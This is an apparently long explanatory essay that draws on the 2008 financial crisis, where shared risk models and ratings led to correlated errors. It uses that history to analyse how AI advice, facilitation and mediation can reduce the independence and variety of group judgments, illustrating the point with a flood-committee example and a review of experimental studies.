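Banks applied this reasoning twice to create the securities that did the most damage. They first pooled subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit records) and sold claims on the payments in layers called tranches. Losses fell on the lowest tranche first and the highest last. Tranches near the bottom were hard to sell, so banks bought them from many pools and repackaged them as collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which had tranches of their own.

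Credit rating agencies, the firms that grade how likely a security is to pay in full, had only short, calm records to work with. Subprime mortgage securities dated from the 1990s, and MacKenzie and Spears (2014) observe in *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* that house prices had risen almost continuously since then, with one fairly mild recession. The agencies had even less evidence for the correlations between securities. When Standard & Poor's introduced a Gaussian model for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) in November 2001, it assumed a correlation of 0.3 between two securities from the same sector, such as subprime mortgages, the same figure it used for two companies in the same industry.

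Correlations measured in calm periods are a poor guide to correlations when markets fall. Danielsson cites a study by Erb, Harvey and Viskanta in which the monthly returns of American and German shares had a correlation of 0.09 when both markets were rising and 0.52 when both were falling. If returns followed a symmetrical bell curve, the two figures would be about equal.

Repackaging made matters worse because the first round of pooling had already removed most of the risks that diversification can remove. In the model, the parts of the scores specific to each borrower cancel out in a very large pool, and losses depend almost entirely on the shared part. If the shared part is the national housing market, the BBB tranches of two such pools will fail in the same conditions, however different the individual borrowers. Yet the rating agencies believed that if one of these securities failed,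 a second had only a very small chance of failing at the same time, according to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official US report on the crisis (2011).

Banks, investors and regulators then came to rely on the agencies' assumptions. Standard & Poor's let anyone download its model, so a bank could check that a planned CDO would get the ratings it wanted without analysing correlation itself. In 2009 MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed such CDOs which correlation model it had used, and got a blank stare. Most CDOs had ratings from at least two agencies, but the Commission found that the agencies usually agreed. Regulations or their own mandates restricted many investment managers to securities with good ratings. A CDO might therefore seem to have passed separate checks by a bank, two agencies, an investor and a regulator, although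 together these checks amounted to roughly one independent forecast.

About 80% of these CDO tranches received the top rating, triple-A, even though they consisted mostly of lower-rated tranches. The ratings attracted buyers, and everyone who helped make the securities earned fees on the volume sold. The three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products, according to an investigation by a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs subcommittee. CDO managers paid so much for BBB tranches that they drove out the traditional buyers, who had carefully examined the underlying mortgages. Their purchases also financed more subprime lending, so the market was making the mortgages riskier by acting on the models' low estimates of risk.

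Large banks kept many of the supposedly safest tranches. Citigroup's chief executive told the Commission that a position worth billions of dollars in highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". Banks also borrowed heavily. By one measure, the big American investment banks had as much as $40 of assets for every dollar of capital in 2007, so a fall of less than 3% in asset values could wipe out a bank's capital.

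When house prices fell, subprime borrowers defaulted in large numbers across many regions at once. The rating agency Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) counted 36,346 tranches of structured securities that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated triple-A. Losses on CDOs made from mortgages and similar assets came to $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at the insurer AIG, $26 billion at Merrill Lynch and $22 billion at UBS.

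A downgraded security does not necessarily lose money. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* summarises work by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig, who found that privately issued mortgage securities had lost only about 6.5% of their pre-crisis market value by the end of 2013. Subprime triple-A securities did comparatively well. These securities were backed directly by mortgages, unlike the CDOs built from their lower tranches, so the worst errors probably came from repackaging those tranches into CDOs. A pension fund can bear a 6.5% loss over several years, but that loss would be too large for a bank that can survive a fall of only 3%.

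Debt also turned price falls into forced sales. A fund with $10 million of capital and $90 million of debt can hold $100 million of assets if its lenders limit its assets to ten times its capital. A 5% price fall cuts its capital to $5 million, which lowers the limit to $50 million. The fund must then sell $45 million of assets, almost half of its remaining $95 million. Those sales lower prices for every other fund with the same assets, and some of those funds must then sell too. The models had treated such price falls as events the banks had no part in causing, although the banks' own lending had helped push prices up and their selling helped push them down.

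### August 2007

Investors who owned no subprime mortgages could also lose money if they used strategies similar to other investors'. In the week of 6 August 2007, a number of hedge funds that chose shares by computer made unprecedented losses. They bought shares that their models ranked highly and bet against shares ranked poorly, so that market-wide gains and losses would roughly cancel. That protects a fund against a general fall in share prices, but not against other funds closing the same bets. When a fund closes its positions, it sells the shares it favoured and buys back the ones it bet against, and both trades hurt everyone who still holds similar positions.

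In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) proposed that quantitative funds' losses that month began when at least one large fund or bank trading desk had to sell quickly, perhaps to meet a lender's demand for cash after losses elsewhere. In their account, these sales caused losses at funds with similar positions, which then came under pressure to sell too. Each fund's risk model could have been reasonable for a fund acting alone but still have missed the danger of other funds selling similar positions.

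Khandani and Lo had no record of which funds sold what, so they had to infer the chain of events. In a later paper (2011), they simulated portfolios built on five common ways of valuing shares, and used transaction data to date the sales. They found signs of a short burst of selling from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August 2007, and a longer one from the market's opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. From 8 August, traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell also seem to have withdrawn some of their money, which left fewer buyers to cushion the sales. The simulations are consistent with funds selling together, but can't show who sold first or why.

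A smaller episode in 2005 followed the same pattern. Several hedge funds had made similar bets on CDO tranches when Standard & Poor's cut General Motors and Ford to "junk" status on 5 May. MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees said that one large fund closed its position, which moved prices against the others and led them to close theirs. On some days the standard copula model could not reproduce market prices at any level of correlation.

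### When everyone acts on the same risk model

Danielsson had set out the general argument seven years before the crisis and condensed it into a deliberately sweeping rule: "A risk model breaks down when used for its intended purpose." Most risk models assume that a market has so many different participants that their actions average out, so measuring risk affects the market no more than forecasting rain affects the weather. But a bank that measures more risk may sell, and its sales move prices. In this respect a risk model is a self-affecting forecast, since using it changes what it predicts.

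Value-at-risk (VaR) limits can push many institutions to sell at once. During the Russian crisis of 1998, the volatility of some assets rose from 16 to 40. Since VaR rises roughly in proportion to volatility, a bank already at its limit would have had to sell about 60% of its holding to get back within it. Many institutions had similar limits and sold volatile assets at the same time, which made prices swing further and buyers harder to find. The stock market crash of 1987 had a partly similar cause. Large investors were using portfolio insurance, which limits losses by trading futures (contracts to buy or sell later at an agreed price). It worked while few of them needed to trade at once, but in the crash they all tried to make the same trades, and the futures market stopped working properly.

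A boom can hide the danger in the same way. *Perceived and actual risk* (Danielsson, 2022) describes how measured risk falls as a bubble grows, while the underlying risk increases. A bank with a fixed VaR limit can then buy more of an asset because its price has been rising smoothly.

The rule about risk models breaking down is too strong. It applies only when many users hold similar positions and must respond in similar ways, and one bank can use a model privately with little effect on the market. Danielsson accepts much of this, noting that risk models are reliable in stable periods and help banks with the risks of individual investments, and that banks did not all trade alike because they built their own models. In 2000, it was still unknown whether regulation had made crises worse, and Danielsson argued only that regulators had not yet shown that it hadn't. The 1987 crash, in which regulation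 played no direct part, suggests that firms can end up in the same trades without official pressure. Two historical cases are also not enough to establish how much of either crisis came from the models and how much from the shock that set it off.

Commenting on a 2011 article by Danielsson, the risk manager Jan-Peter Onstwedder accepted that models have shortcomings but said he still needed something "practical, objective, and understandable" to set limits and start discussions (VoxEU later quoted his comment). This is a fair challenge, because a bank without a VaR limit has to rely on a trader's word. But it is a better argument for using VaR to question a position than for making every bank sell when the figure rises.

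### Practitioners who knew the flaws

In February 2009 Wired's *The formula that killed Wall Street* made Li's formula famous as a cause of the crisis, describing it as a simple and elegant equation that bond investors, banks, ratings agencies and regulators all adopted. MacKenzie and Spears found that the "quants", the specialists who built and ran the models in banks and hedge funds, did not fit the impression the article might give, that bankers trusted mathematics they didn't understand.

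Five of eight quants interviewed before the crisis, mainly about other matters, volunteered a view of the Gaussian copula. Four were critical, including people who had helped to develop it, and one called it "fundamentally flawed". The most junior of the five came closest to defending it, but agreed that it underestimated extreme events. All five knew that it needed different correlations to match the prices of different tranches of the same CDO, although in theory one correlation should have fitted them all. Five people are a small sample, but they made their criticisms before the losses, so hindsight can't explain them.

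Most of the critics went on using the copula because of how banks paid and supervised traders. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year deal for $100 million, and a model values it at $95 million. The bank can record the $5 million difference as profit at once, which raises the trader's bonus that year, or spread it over ten years, by which time the trader has probably left. Auditors were much more willing to accept immediate profit if the bank used the standard model. Risk controllers used the same model to judge whether a trade was safe, and every month a data service compared each bank's valuations with those of its rivals. A quant with a more accurate model would have looked wrong by all these checks, and might have lost money for years before other banks' prices moved to match. J.P. Morgan's quants had developed the version that became standard, but the bank adopted it internally only a year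 later, because everyone else had.

Ratings gave people a reason to exploit the model's errors. Two interviewees used optimisation programs to search for the highest-yielding securities that would still produce a CDO with large triple-A tranches. High yields usually mean that other investors see high risk, so such a search tends to select securities whose risk is lower in the rating model than in other investors' judgment. An error that would be modest in a random selection of securities becomes large when people use the model to choose them.

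MacKenzie and Spears also reject the charge against Li. Most of the fatal losses came from CDOs made of mortgage securities, which the rating agencies had assessed mainly with older one-period models and the banks' derivatives quants had usually not modelled at all. The quants' own copula trades lost money too, sometimes a billion dollars at a bank, but not enough to destroy it. The Commission likewise blamed people, and concluded that the crisis was avoidable and did not come from "computer models gone haywire". It still found that banks and agencies had too often let models replace judgment.

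These accounts describe different people, so they conflict less than they seem to. The sceptical quants mostly worked on corporate debt, while other departments built the mortgage CDOs. Incentives alone can explain why traders sold CDOs they distrusted, but they explain less well why Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept so many of the top tranches. The Commission's explanation is that such firms had "believed their own models". The triple-A ratings came from the model, and the fees, bonuses and ratings rules gave people who doubted it little reason to object. Training staff to be more sceptical would not have been enough, because many of the people who understood the model best already doubted it.

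### What carries over to AI advice

Shared assumptions are the clearest parallel. AI systems that share training text and news reports resemble the banks and agencies that relied on the same calm years of house prices. Finance could face the problem again more directly. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, warned that common weaknesses in widely used AI models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. The comparison may be weaker outside finance, because one firm's forced sales in 2007 could deepen other firms' losses, while a council that underestimates its flood risk doesn't raise the river level for the next council.

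Official endorsement can make a shared error harder to correct. If a ministry approved one forecasting system for flood planning, an officer who followed a wrong forecast could cite the approval in their defense, while one who overruled the system would have to defend a personal judgment. Like the quants, officers might go along with a figure they privately doubted.

Both kinds of model can give false precision. Danielsson (2008), in *Blame the Models*, complained that people seemed to care more about having a number for risk than about having a correct one. An AI system that puts the chance of flooding at 17.3% may reassure councillors whether or not the figure is correct. Running it thirty times and reporting the spread won't necessarily help, since the runs can share most of their error. Officers could instead change an assumption, such as how fast the culverts silt up, and tell councillors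 how far the estimate moves. In the mortgage example, changing the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 would have made the weakness obvious.

Before 2008, banking rules tied capital to value-at-risk (VaR) estimates, and investment rules tied what funds could buy to credit ratings, so institutions had to act on these numbers whether or not they believed them. Danielsson's *Why do we rely so much on models when we know they can't be trusted?* argues that regulation depends on models even more now than it did in 2007. Those rules were written for statistical risk models. No comparable rule obliges a council to build a barrier when a language model's forecast passes 20%, so councillors can ask for the reasons behind the forecast, consult the lock-keeper and vote against the barrier.

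AI forecasts are also easier to check than credit ratings if the questions settle soon. A system that answers several hundred questions about the next three months has a track record within a year, whereas a triple-A rating on a ten-year CDO might not be seriously tested until house prices fell. Daily VaR could be checked just as quickly, but mostly on ordinary days. The officers' flood estimate has the same weakness. They can score the system on this winter's river levels, but good forecasts of ordinary high water are weak evidence that it can predict the flood that would overtop the wall.

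## AI advice crowds out what members know

Councillors can overrule an AI forecast, but this helps little if none of them still disagrees with it after reading it. The lock-keeper's knowledge of the jammed gate and the shopkeeper's knowledge of the blocked drains can correct a forecast that leaves out these problems only if the committee still gives that knowledge some weight when it decides. Good advice can lead members to give what they know so little weight that the group becomes less accurate even though each member becomes more accurate.

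### Better members, worse average

Suppose the five members of a flood committee each estimate how far the barrier will run over budget, in percentage points. Nobody tends to guess high or low, and their errors are independent, with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 20 points. The average of the five estimates then has a typical error of 20/√5, or about 8.9 points.

An AI forecasting system also makes an estimate, with a typical error of 15 points that is unbiased and independent of the members' errors. Since the AI is more accurate than any one member, each member sensibly gives it more than half the weight. The weight that makes a member's blended estimate as accurate as possible is

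20² / (20² + 15²) = 400/625 = 64%

The typical error of a blended estimate is √(0.64² × 15² + 0.36² × 20²), or 12 points, so the advice has cut every member's error from 20 to 12. But when the committee averages the five blended estimates, its typical error is

√(0.64² × 15² + 0.36² × 20²/5) = 10.1 points

The group did better without the advice, at 8.9. Averaging shrinks the members' own errors, but all five blended estimates contain 64% of the same AI error, which averaging doesn't reduce. In the terms used earlier for similar models, the members' errors correlate at 0.64 with the advice, which makes five members equivalent to 1.4 independent ones.

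The officers can avoid this loss by collecting the five members' estimates before anyone sees the AI's, averaging them, and then combining that average with the AI's estimate once. The AI is more accurate than any member but less accurate than the members' average, so its estimate should get only 26% of the weight. The group's typical error then falls to 7.7. The weight doesn't need to be exact, since counting the AI as a sixth member (17%) gives an error of 7.9.

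| Members | No AI | Every member blends in the AI | AI added once, at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 9.7 | 4.3 |

Copying the AI still helps groups of three or fewer, because they have little independent knowledge to lose. In a group of 20, copying more than doubles the error.

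The harm from copying the AI depends heavily on how independent the members' errors are. If their errors correlate at only 0.2, the unaided average of five members has a typical error of 12 points, and copying the AI reduces it to 10.5. With these numbers, copying hurts a committee of five only if the correlation is below about 0.08, and it hurts a very large group only if the correlation is below about 0.26. Many real committees are probably above those thresholds. Counting the AI's estimate once, at the best weight, is more accurate than copying in all these cases.

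The harm also depends on how much weight members give the advice. In the original example, the AI makes the group less accurate only if each member gives it more than about 52% of the weight. The group would be most accurate if each member gave it 26%, but then a member's own typical error would be 15.3 points instead of 12. A councillor who wants to be right personally therefore has a reason to give the AI more weight than is best for the committee.

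*Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) describes the same trade-off between individual accuracy and variety of predictions for decision aids in general.

### Why members lean on the advice

Anchoring is the tendency to make estimates close to a number one has just seen, even an irrelevant one. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 demonstration, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65, though they had no reason to think the wheel's number was informative. A councillor who distrusts an AI forecast may therefore still move their own estimate towards it.

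Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine against contrary evidence, or to stop looking for problems that the machine hasn't flagged. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) showed both in a simulated flight task. Some participants missed events when an automated monitor failed to report them, and some followed its wrong instructions although their other instruments contradicted it. According to *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), people are especially likely to default to an AI's suggestions when they are short of time and know that it usually outperforms them. Both conditions could easily hold in a council meeting with a long agenda and a forecasting system that has a good record.

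An information cascade can suppress what members know even when everyone reasons correctly. Suppose an AI's yes-or-no answer is right 75% of the time, and each of five members has private evidence that is right 70% of the time. The members see the AI's answer and then speak in turn. If the first speaker's evidence contradicts the AI, the speaker should side with the AI, because it is more reliable. The first speaker therefore gives the AI's answer whatever their private evidence was, and the next speaker learns nothing from hearing it. The same reasoning applies to every later speaker, so all five members endorse the AI's answer and the committee is right 75% of the time.

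If the members had written down their answers before seeing the AI's, a simple majority would have been right 84% of the time, assuming that their evidence was independent and that both answers were equally likely beforehand. The best rule, which keeps the AI's answer unless at least four of the five members disagree with it, would have been right 86% of the time. A chair who saw all five members endorse the AI's answer might take this as strong support, although their agreement adds no information to that answer. Training members to reason better would not help, because in this example they already make the best use of what they have heard.

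### When people copy people

Human groups had this problem before AI. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland, such as its population density, and had each student answer every question five times. For some questions, the students saw no one else's answers. For others, they saw either the average of their group of twelve or all the individual estimates. When students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become clearly more accurate.

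Other experiments found the opposite effect on accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work from 2019 in which social influence made crowds more accurate and less polarised, even on politically charged questions. The two results are compatible. When everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards the average, the average stays the same and only the variety of views shrinks, but the average improves when the people furthest from the truth move most. *Social Learning and the Accuracy-Risk Trade-off in the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2020) attributes the harm to the correlated beliefs people can form when they share information.

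Unlike a neighbour's guess, an AI forecast can bring in evidence that nobody in the group has. The Zurich students lost variety in their estimates without gaining new information, whereas a committee with a good forecast loses variety but gains information. AI advice should therefore harm groups less often than peer influence does, unless members give it so much weight that the loss of variety outweighs the new information.

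### Experiments on people who decide with AI

Most of the evidence comes from individuals. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, so it describes an earlier generation of systems. It found that people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone mainly on decision tasks, and tended to do better on tasks where they created something. Its comparisons cannot show whether several people using the same AI adviser decide well as a group.

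In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a language model to consult. One group's assistant followed the methods of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Another group's was designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events happen). The control group had a less advanced model. Both of the more advanced assistants raised accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group. One question had an outsized effect on the results, and without it the gains were 41% for the superforecasting assistant and 29% for the overconfident one.

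Surprisingly, a deliberately poor adviser helped a lot. People may have benefited from the facts it supplied and discounted its bolder claims. Schoenegger and colleagues also checked whether the advice reduced the variety of predictions enough to damage the crowd's combined forecast, and found no consistent evidence that it did. This result counts against the five-member example as a description of what usually happens, though six questions are too few to rule out the effect.

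The most likely explanation is that people discount advice. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets, with over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. On average, a person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. When they disagreed and the AI was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 80% of the time. How often people switch answers isn't the same as how much weight they give advice in an average, but people who switch this rarely would probably give the AI less than the 52% weight at which the committee of five starts to lose.

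That protection may weaken as AI improves. The AI in these datasets was right 77% of the time, and a person who has seen a system succeed in 95 cases out of 100 has good reason to defer to it more. Experienced users already seem to defer more. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two writing experiments in which participants who kept more of the AI's text also reported substantially more experience with AI. Heavier reliance is no problem for a person working alone if the system deserves it, but in a committee it means that more members make the same error.

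Advice from several AIs at once might show members that the matter is still open. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested panels of AI advisers on judgments about income, reoffending and dating. Three advisers improved people's accuracy in most cases, whether or not the advisers agreed with each other. With five, accuracy rose when four of them agreed, but not significantly when the panel split almost evenly. An even split is accurate information if the evidence is balanced, and it leaves members free to use what they know, but it doesn't help a member who has no other information.

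### AI that asks questions instead of giving answers

An AI facilitator can also help a group without supplying an estimate, by watching the discussion, prompting quiet members and summarising what people have said. This is meant to counter the tendency of groups, even without AI, to discuss mostly facts that everyone already has. Researchers study this tendency with hidden-profile tasks, in which each member receives some facts that the others lack. The best option looks inferior to each member alone, and the group can identify it only by pooling the facts.

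Two trials published in 2026 had different results. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 138 groups of three people choose between candidates for an academic job. The LLM facilitator could summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too early. It had no information about the candidates' ratings or which one was best. All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of groups without the facilitator and in 56.5% of groups with it.

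Accuracy rose just as much whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. Without help, members shared an average of 1.7 private facts about the best candidate. They shared 2.3 with messages to the whole group and 1.9 with private messages, though the increase with private messages was too small to distinguish from chance.

Better pooling of facts may explain only part of the gain. The study counted a group as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to reach unanimity. They also exchanged about 60% more messages of agreement. In some groups without a facilitator, two members may have chosen the right candidate and one a different candidate, which the study would have scored as a failure. For a council that decides by majority, the benefit could be smaller than the headline figures.

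*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, in which 281 groups of five chose a city for a sporting event. AI facilitation brought out 2.9 more of the 30 possible facts. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the AI-facilitated groups, compared with 39% of the unaided groups. But 23% of the AI-facilitated groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of the unaided groups, a difference that chance could easily explain. Human volunteers acting as facilitators didn't improve the decisions either.

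The groups in this trial often had the facts they needed and didn't use them. Counting the good and bad points that members mentioned would have identified the best city in 63% of the AI-facilitated groups. The groups' choices followed what members said about the early favourite much more closely than what they said about the best city. So even if the lock-keeper mentions the jammed gate, the committee still has to take it into account when it decides.

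The trials differed in several ways that could explain the contrast. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model, smaller groups and a facilitator that argued against early agreement. They also told participants the exact rule for identifying the best candidate, which a council never has. Perhaps the most important difference is that each member's facts in the hiring task pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to argue, while all five members' facts in the city task pointed to the same wrong city. A committee whose members have all read the same mistaken forecast starts out much like the groups in the city task, and a facilitator may have trouble correcting the mistake.

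Neither facilitator had any facts about the options, so neither could anchor the group on its own estimate. A council that wants this benefit should keep the facilitator separate from the forecasting system, because a facilitator given the forecast might steer its questions and summaries towards it.

### Fewer options to choose from

AI can narrow the options a group considers before anyone makes an estimate. The river city could build the barrier, raise the old wall, restore the flood plain upstream, or buy out the most exposed homes. If councillors and residents all ask a chatbot what the options are, they may arrive with much the same list and reasons.

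Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar such lists might be. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and used the embeddings to score how similar pairs of answers were, with identical texts scoring 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average, and DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's used some of the same phrases to describe a phone case. Asking a second chatbot may therefore add little, for much the same reason that a second model's forecast adds little.

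These scores make the similarity look greater than it is. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20% to 32% of them also scored above 0.8. Two answers to one request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, which raises their score even when their ideas differ. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs with different ideas, so a real effect remains, but its size is unknown because neither team collected people's answers to the same requests.

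Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the original study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, with 15 newer models. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, but the rest included many rarer comparisons, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. A council officer who asks for the best flood defence will probably get the most common suggestion, but the model can often produce unusual ones too, and may do so if the officer asks for ten different kinds.

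Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) studied people's use of AI answers in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*. They asked people to explain odd situations, such as the stars disappearing one by one. People suggested a passing cloud, aliens who drain the stars' energy, and an artist erasing an illusion. The AI's answers included a drifting sheet of dark matter, a living sheet of dark-matter-like organisms, and a living wave of dark matter, which are each imaginative but are all roughly the same idea.

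In one part of the study, participants could accept or decline the AI's help. The table shows each arrangement's results relative to those of people who worked alone, which are set to 1.

| Help on offer | Share who accepted | Quality | Variety across people | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer | 50% | 1.24 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| A draft to edit | 53% | 1.03 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Ideas to write up | 67% | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.88 |

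People who could accept a finished AI answer improved their answers the most and saved the most time, but variety among the answers fell by 16% even though only half of them accepted. When the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the answers, variety held up but the gain in quality disappeared. Each arrangement had only about 50 participants, so differences of a few percentage points may be noise. In the main experiments, variety also held up better when the AI drew on five different models and a range of invented personas. In some of those arrangements, variety was highest when only part of the group used AI, because the AI's answers then added to the human ones instead of replacing them.

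The loss can be much smaller when the AI only comments on a person's work. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) analysed short essays by 247 people, some of whom received brief AI feedback as they wrote. One assistant raised quality by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. It also raised the average similarity of ideas across essays from 0.735 to 0.748, a statistically detectable but tiny difference. With two assistants in different roles, such as pressing counterarguments and checking evidence, the similarity was 0.737, about the same as with no AI. But writers with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

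Some studies report much larger losses of variety. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4's did. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that sets of ideas developed with AI's help were also less varied. In the most extreme case, a toy-design task, only 6% of the ideas generated with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of the human ideas. In a milder case from the same review, 52,000 chess players improved with AI feedback on their games, but their opening moves became more alike.

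Less variety among proposals does not always lead to a worse decision. A council builds one flood defence, so it cares about the best proposal it can recognise, and a narrower set may contain fewer bad ones, as the AI-assisted residents' proposals did in Kirklees. But less variety can also make the best proposal much worse. If the quality of proposals follows a bell curve, the best of 20 independent proposals is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of five is about 1.2 above it. If an AI left 20 residents with the equivalent of five distinct proposals, it would have to raise average quality by about 0.7 standard deviations for the best proposal to be as good as before.

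Varied wording is a poor sign of varied thinking. In Jo and Raghavan's short-story experiment, the AI's first drafts shared many phrases, but after participants edited them, the stories overlapped in wording about as much as unaided ones. The AI-assisted stories were still more alike on measures that also capture content and style. Residents who rewrite a chatbot's objection to the barrier in their own words may likewise send letters that look independent but share one line of reasoning. The effect could also build over time. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Epistemic Risks* that people and AI systems now draw on each other's output in a loop that already makes both more uniform.

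### Writing down one's own view first

Judging by the arithmetic for the committee of five, members could reduce this problem with little effort by recording their own estimates, options and reasons before they see the AI's. The officers would then combine the estimates with the AI's forecast only once, and the discussion would start from the members' notes.

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2024) supports combining human and machine forecasts once, though in its experiment the models received the advice. Two models saw the median forecast of a human crowd and could revise their own. Their accuracy improved by 17% to 28%, but averaging the original human and machine forecasts was more accurate still.

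Berger and colleagues compared two ways of combining human and AI judgments. In the usual arrangement, a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. In the alternative, a person and the AI answer separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they differ. Using judgments that people had already made without AI, the researchers calculated that the alternative would have been more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

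Part of that advantage probably comes from the extra person, not the order. The separate method needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so it used more human labour than the usual method. It was about 10 points more accurate than the usual method when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, because the tiebreaker often made the same mistake as the AI. The separate method is therefore more accurate overall only if the AI is right more often than it is wrong.

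Independent judgments are also useless if people have nothing to contribute. In one dataset, participants who tried to spot fake hotel reviews on their own were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance. On that task, people who received the AI's answer with an explanation sometimes did better than the separate method. A committee that knows nothing about construction costs should probably take the AI's estimate of the overrun and spend its time on questions its members know something about.

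The evidence for having members work before they see the AI's output is weaker for options and reasons. In Jo and Raghavan's short-story experiment, all participants spent up to five minutes planning without AI before some of them gained access to it. The stories written with AI were still more alike than those written without it. Planning didn't remove the effect, and the experiment can't show how much it helped because no group skipped it. Most of the recovered variety came later, when people edited. The AI's first drafts were 43% more similar to each other than the final AI-assisted texts were. In their larger experiment, on product pitches, a bonus for originality made AI-assisted texts more varied on six of seven measures, though still less varied than unaided ones. A council could similarly encourage originality by asking each member for one option or objection missing from the AI's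 list.

The remedy also assumes that members' first views are their own. If five councillors each ask a chatbot about the barrier the night before and then write down "independent" estimates, the average includes the AI's view five times. As with models, the most valuable person to add to a group is the one who differs most from the others, according to *When is a crowd wise?* (2014). An officer could therefore ask members what their estimates are based on, and give more discussion time to a reading from the sluice gate than to another summary of the same reports. The officer could also keep the first estimates and compare them with the barrier's final cost, which would give the council some evidence of how much weight its members and the AI deserve next time.

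## AI mediators that misstate what a group thinks

Even if every resident on the river city's panel writes down an independent view, someone has to combine those views into a text that councillors can read. An AI mediator can do this in seconds, but the councillors then learn what residents think mainly from its text. If that text omits the boatyard tenants' views or is worded slightly in favour of the barrier, the council may vote for something residents don't support.

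### How the Habermas Machine works

The Habermas Machine takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who emphasised the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. It consists of two language models. A generative model writes candidate statements for the group, and a reward model predicts how much each member would agree with each candidate. Tessler and colleagues, who include the machine's developers, describe the procedure:

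1. Each member privately writes a short paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, with reasons.
2. The generative model reads all the opinions and writes a set of candidate statements (32, for example) that combine them in different ways.
3. The reward model uses each member's paragraph to predict how that member would rank the candidates.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as ballots in a simulated election and counts them with a ranked-voting rule. Members see the winner, or rank the top few themselves.
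5. Members write critiques of the winning statement.
6. The generative model writes revised candidates that take account of the critiques, and the system holds another election.
7. Members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

In the developers' trials this took about 15 minutes per question, and members never spoke to one another.

The simulated election contributed more to members' approval than any other part of the system. The reward model was small and old, but it predicted people's rankings better than a much larger general-purpose model because the developers had trained it on real rankings. A council that pastes residents' comments into an ordinary chatbot gets a mediator without the simulated election.

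### What the trials found

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports trials with 5,734 participants in the UK. Participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. That margin is modest, and the human mediators were untrained people from the same pool as the participants, so a professional facilitator might have done better.

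Groups were also less divided after using the machine, but not after reading other members' opinions without a mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI tools for deliberation, points out that support tended to grow more for majority positions than for minority ones.

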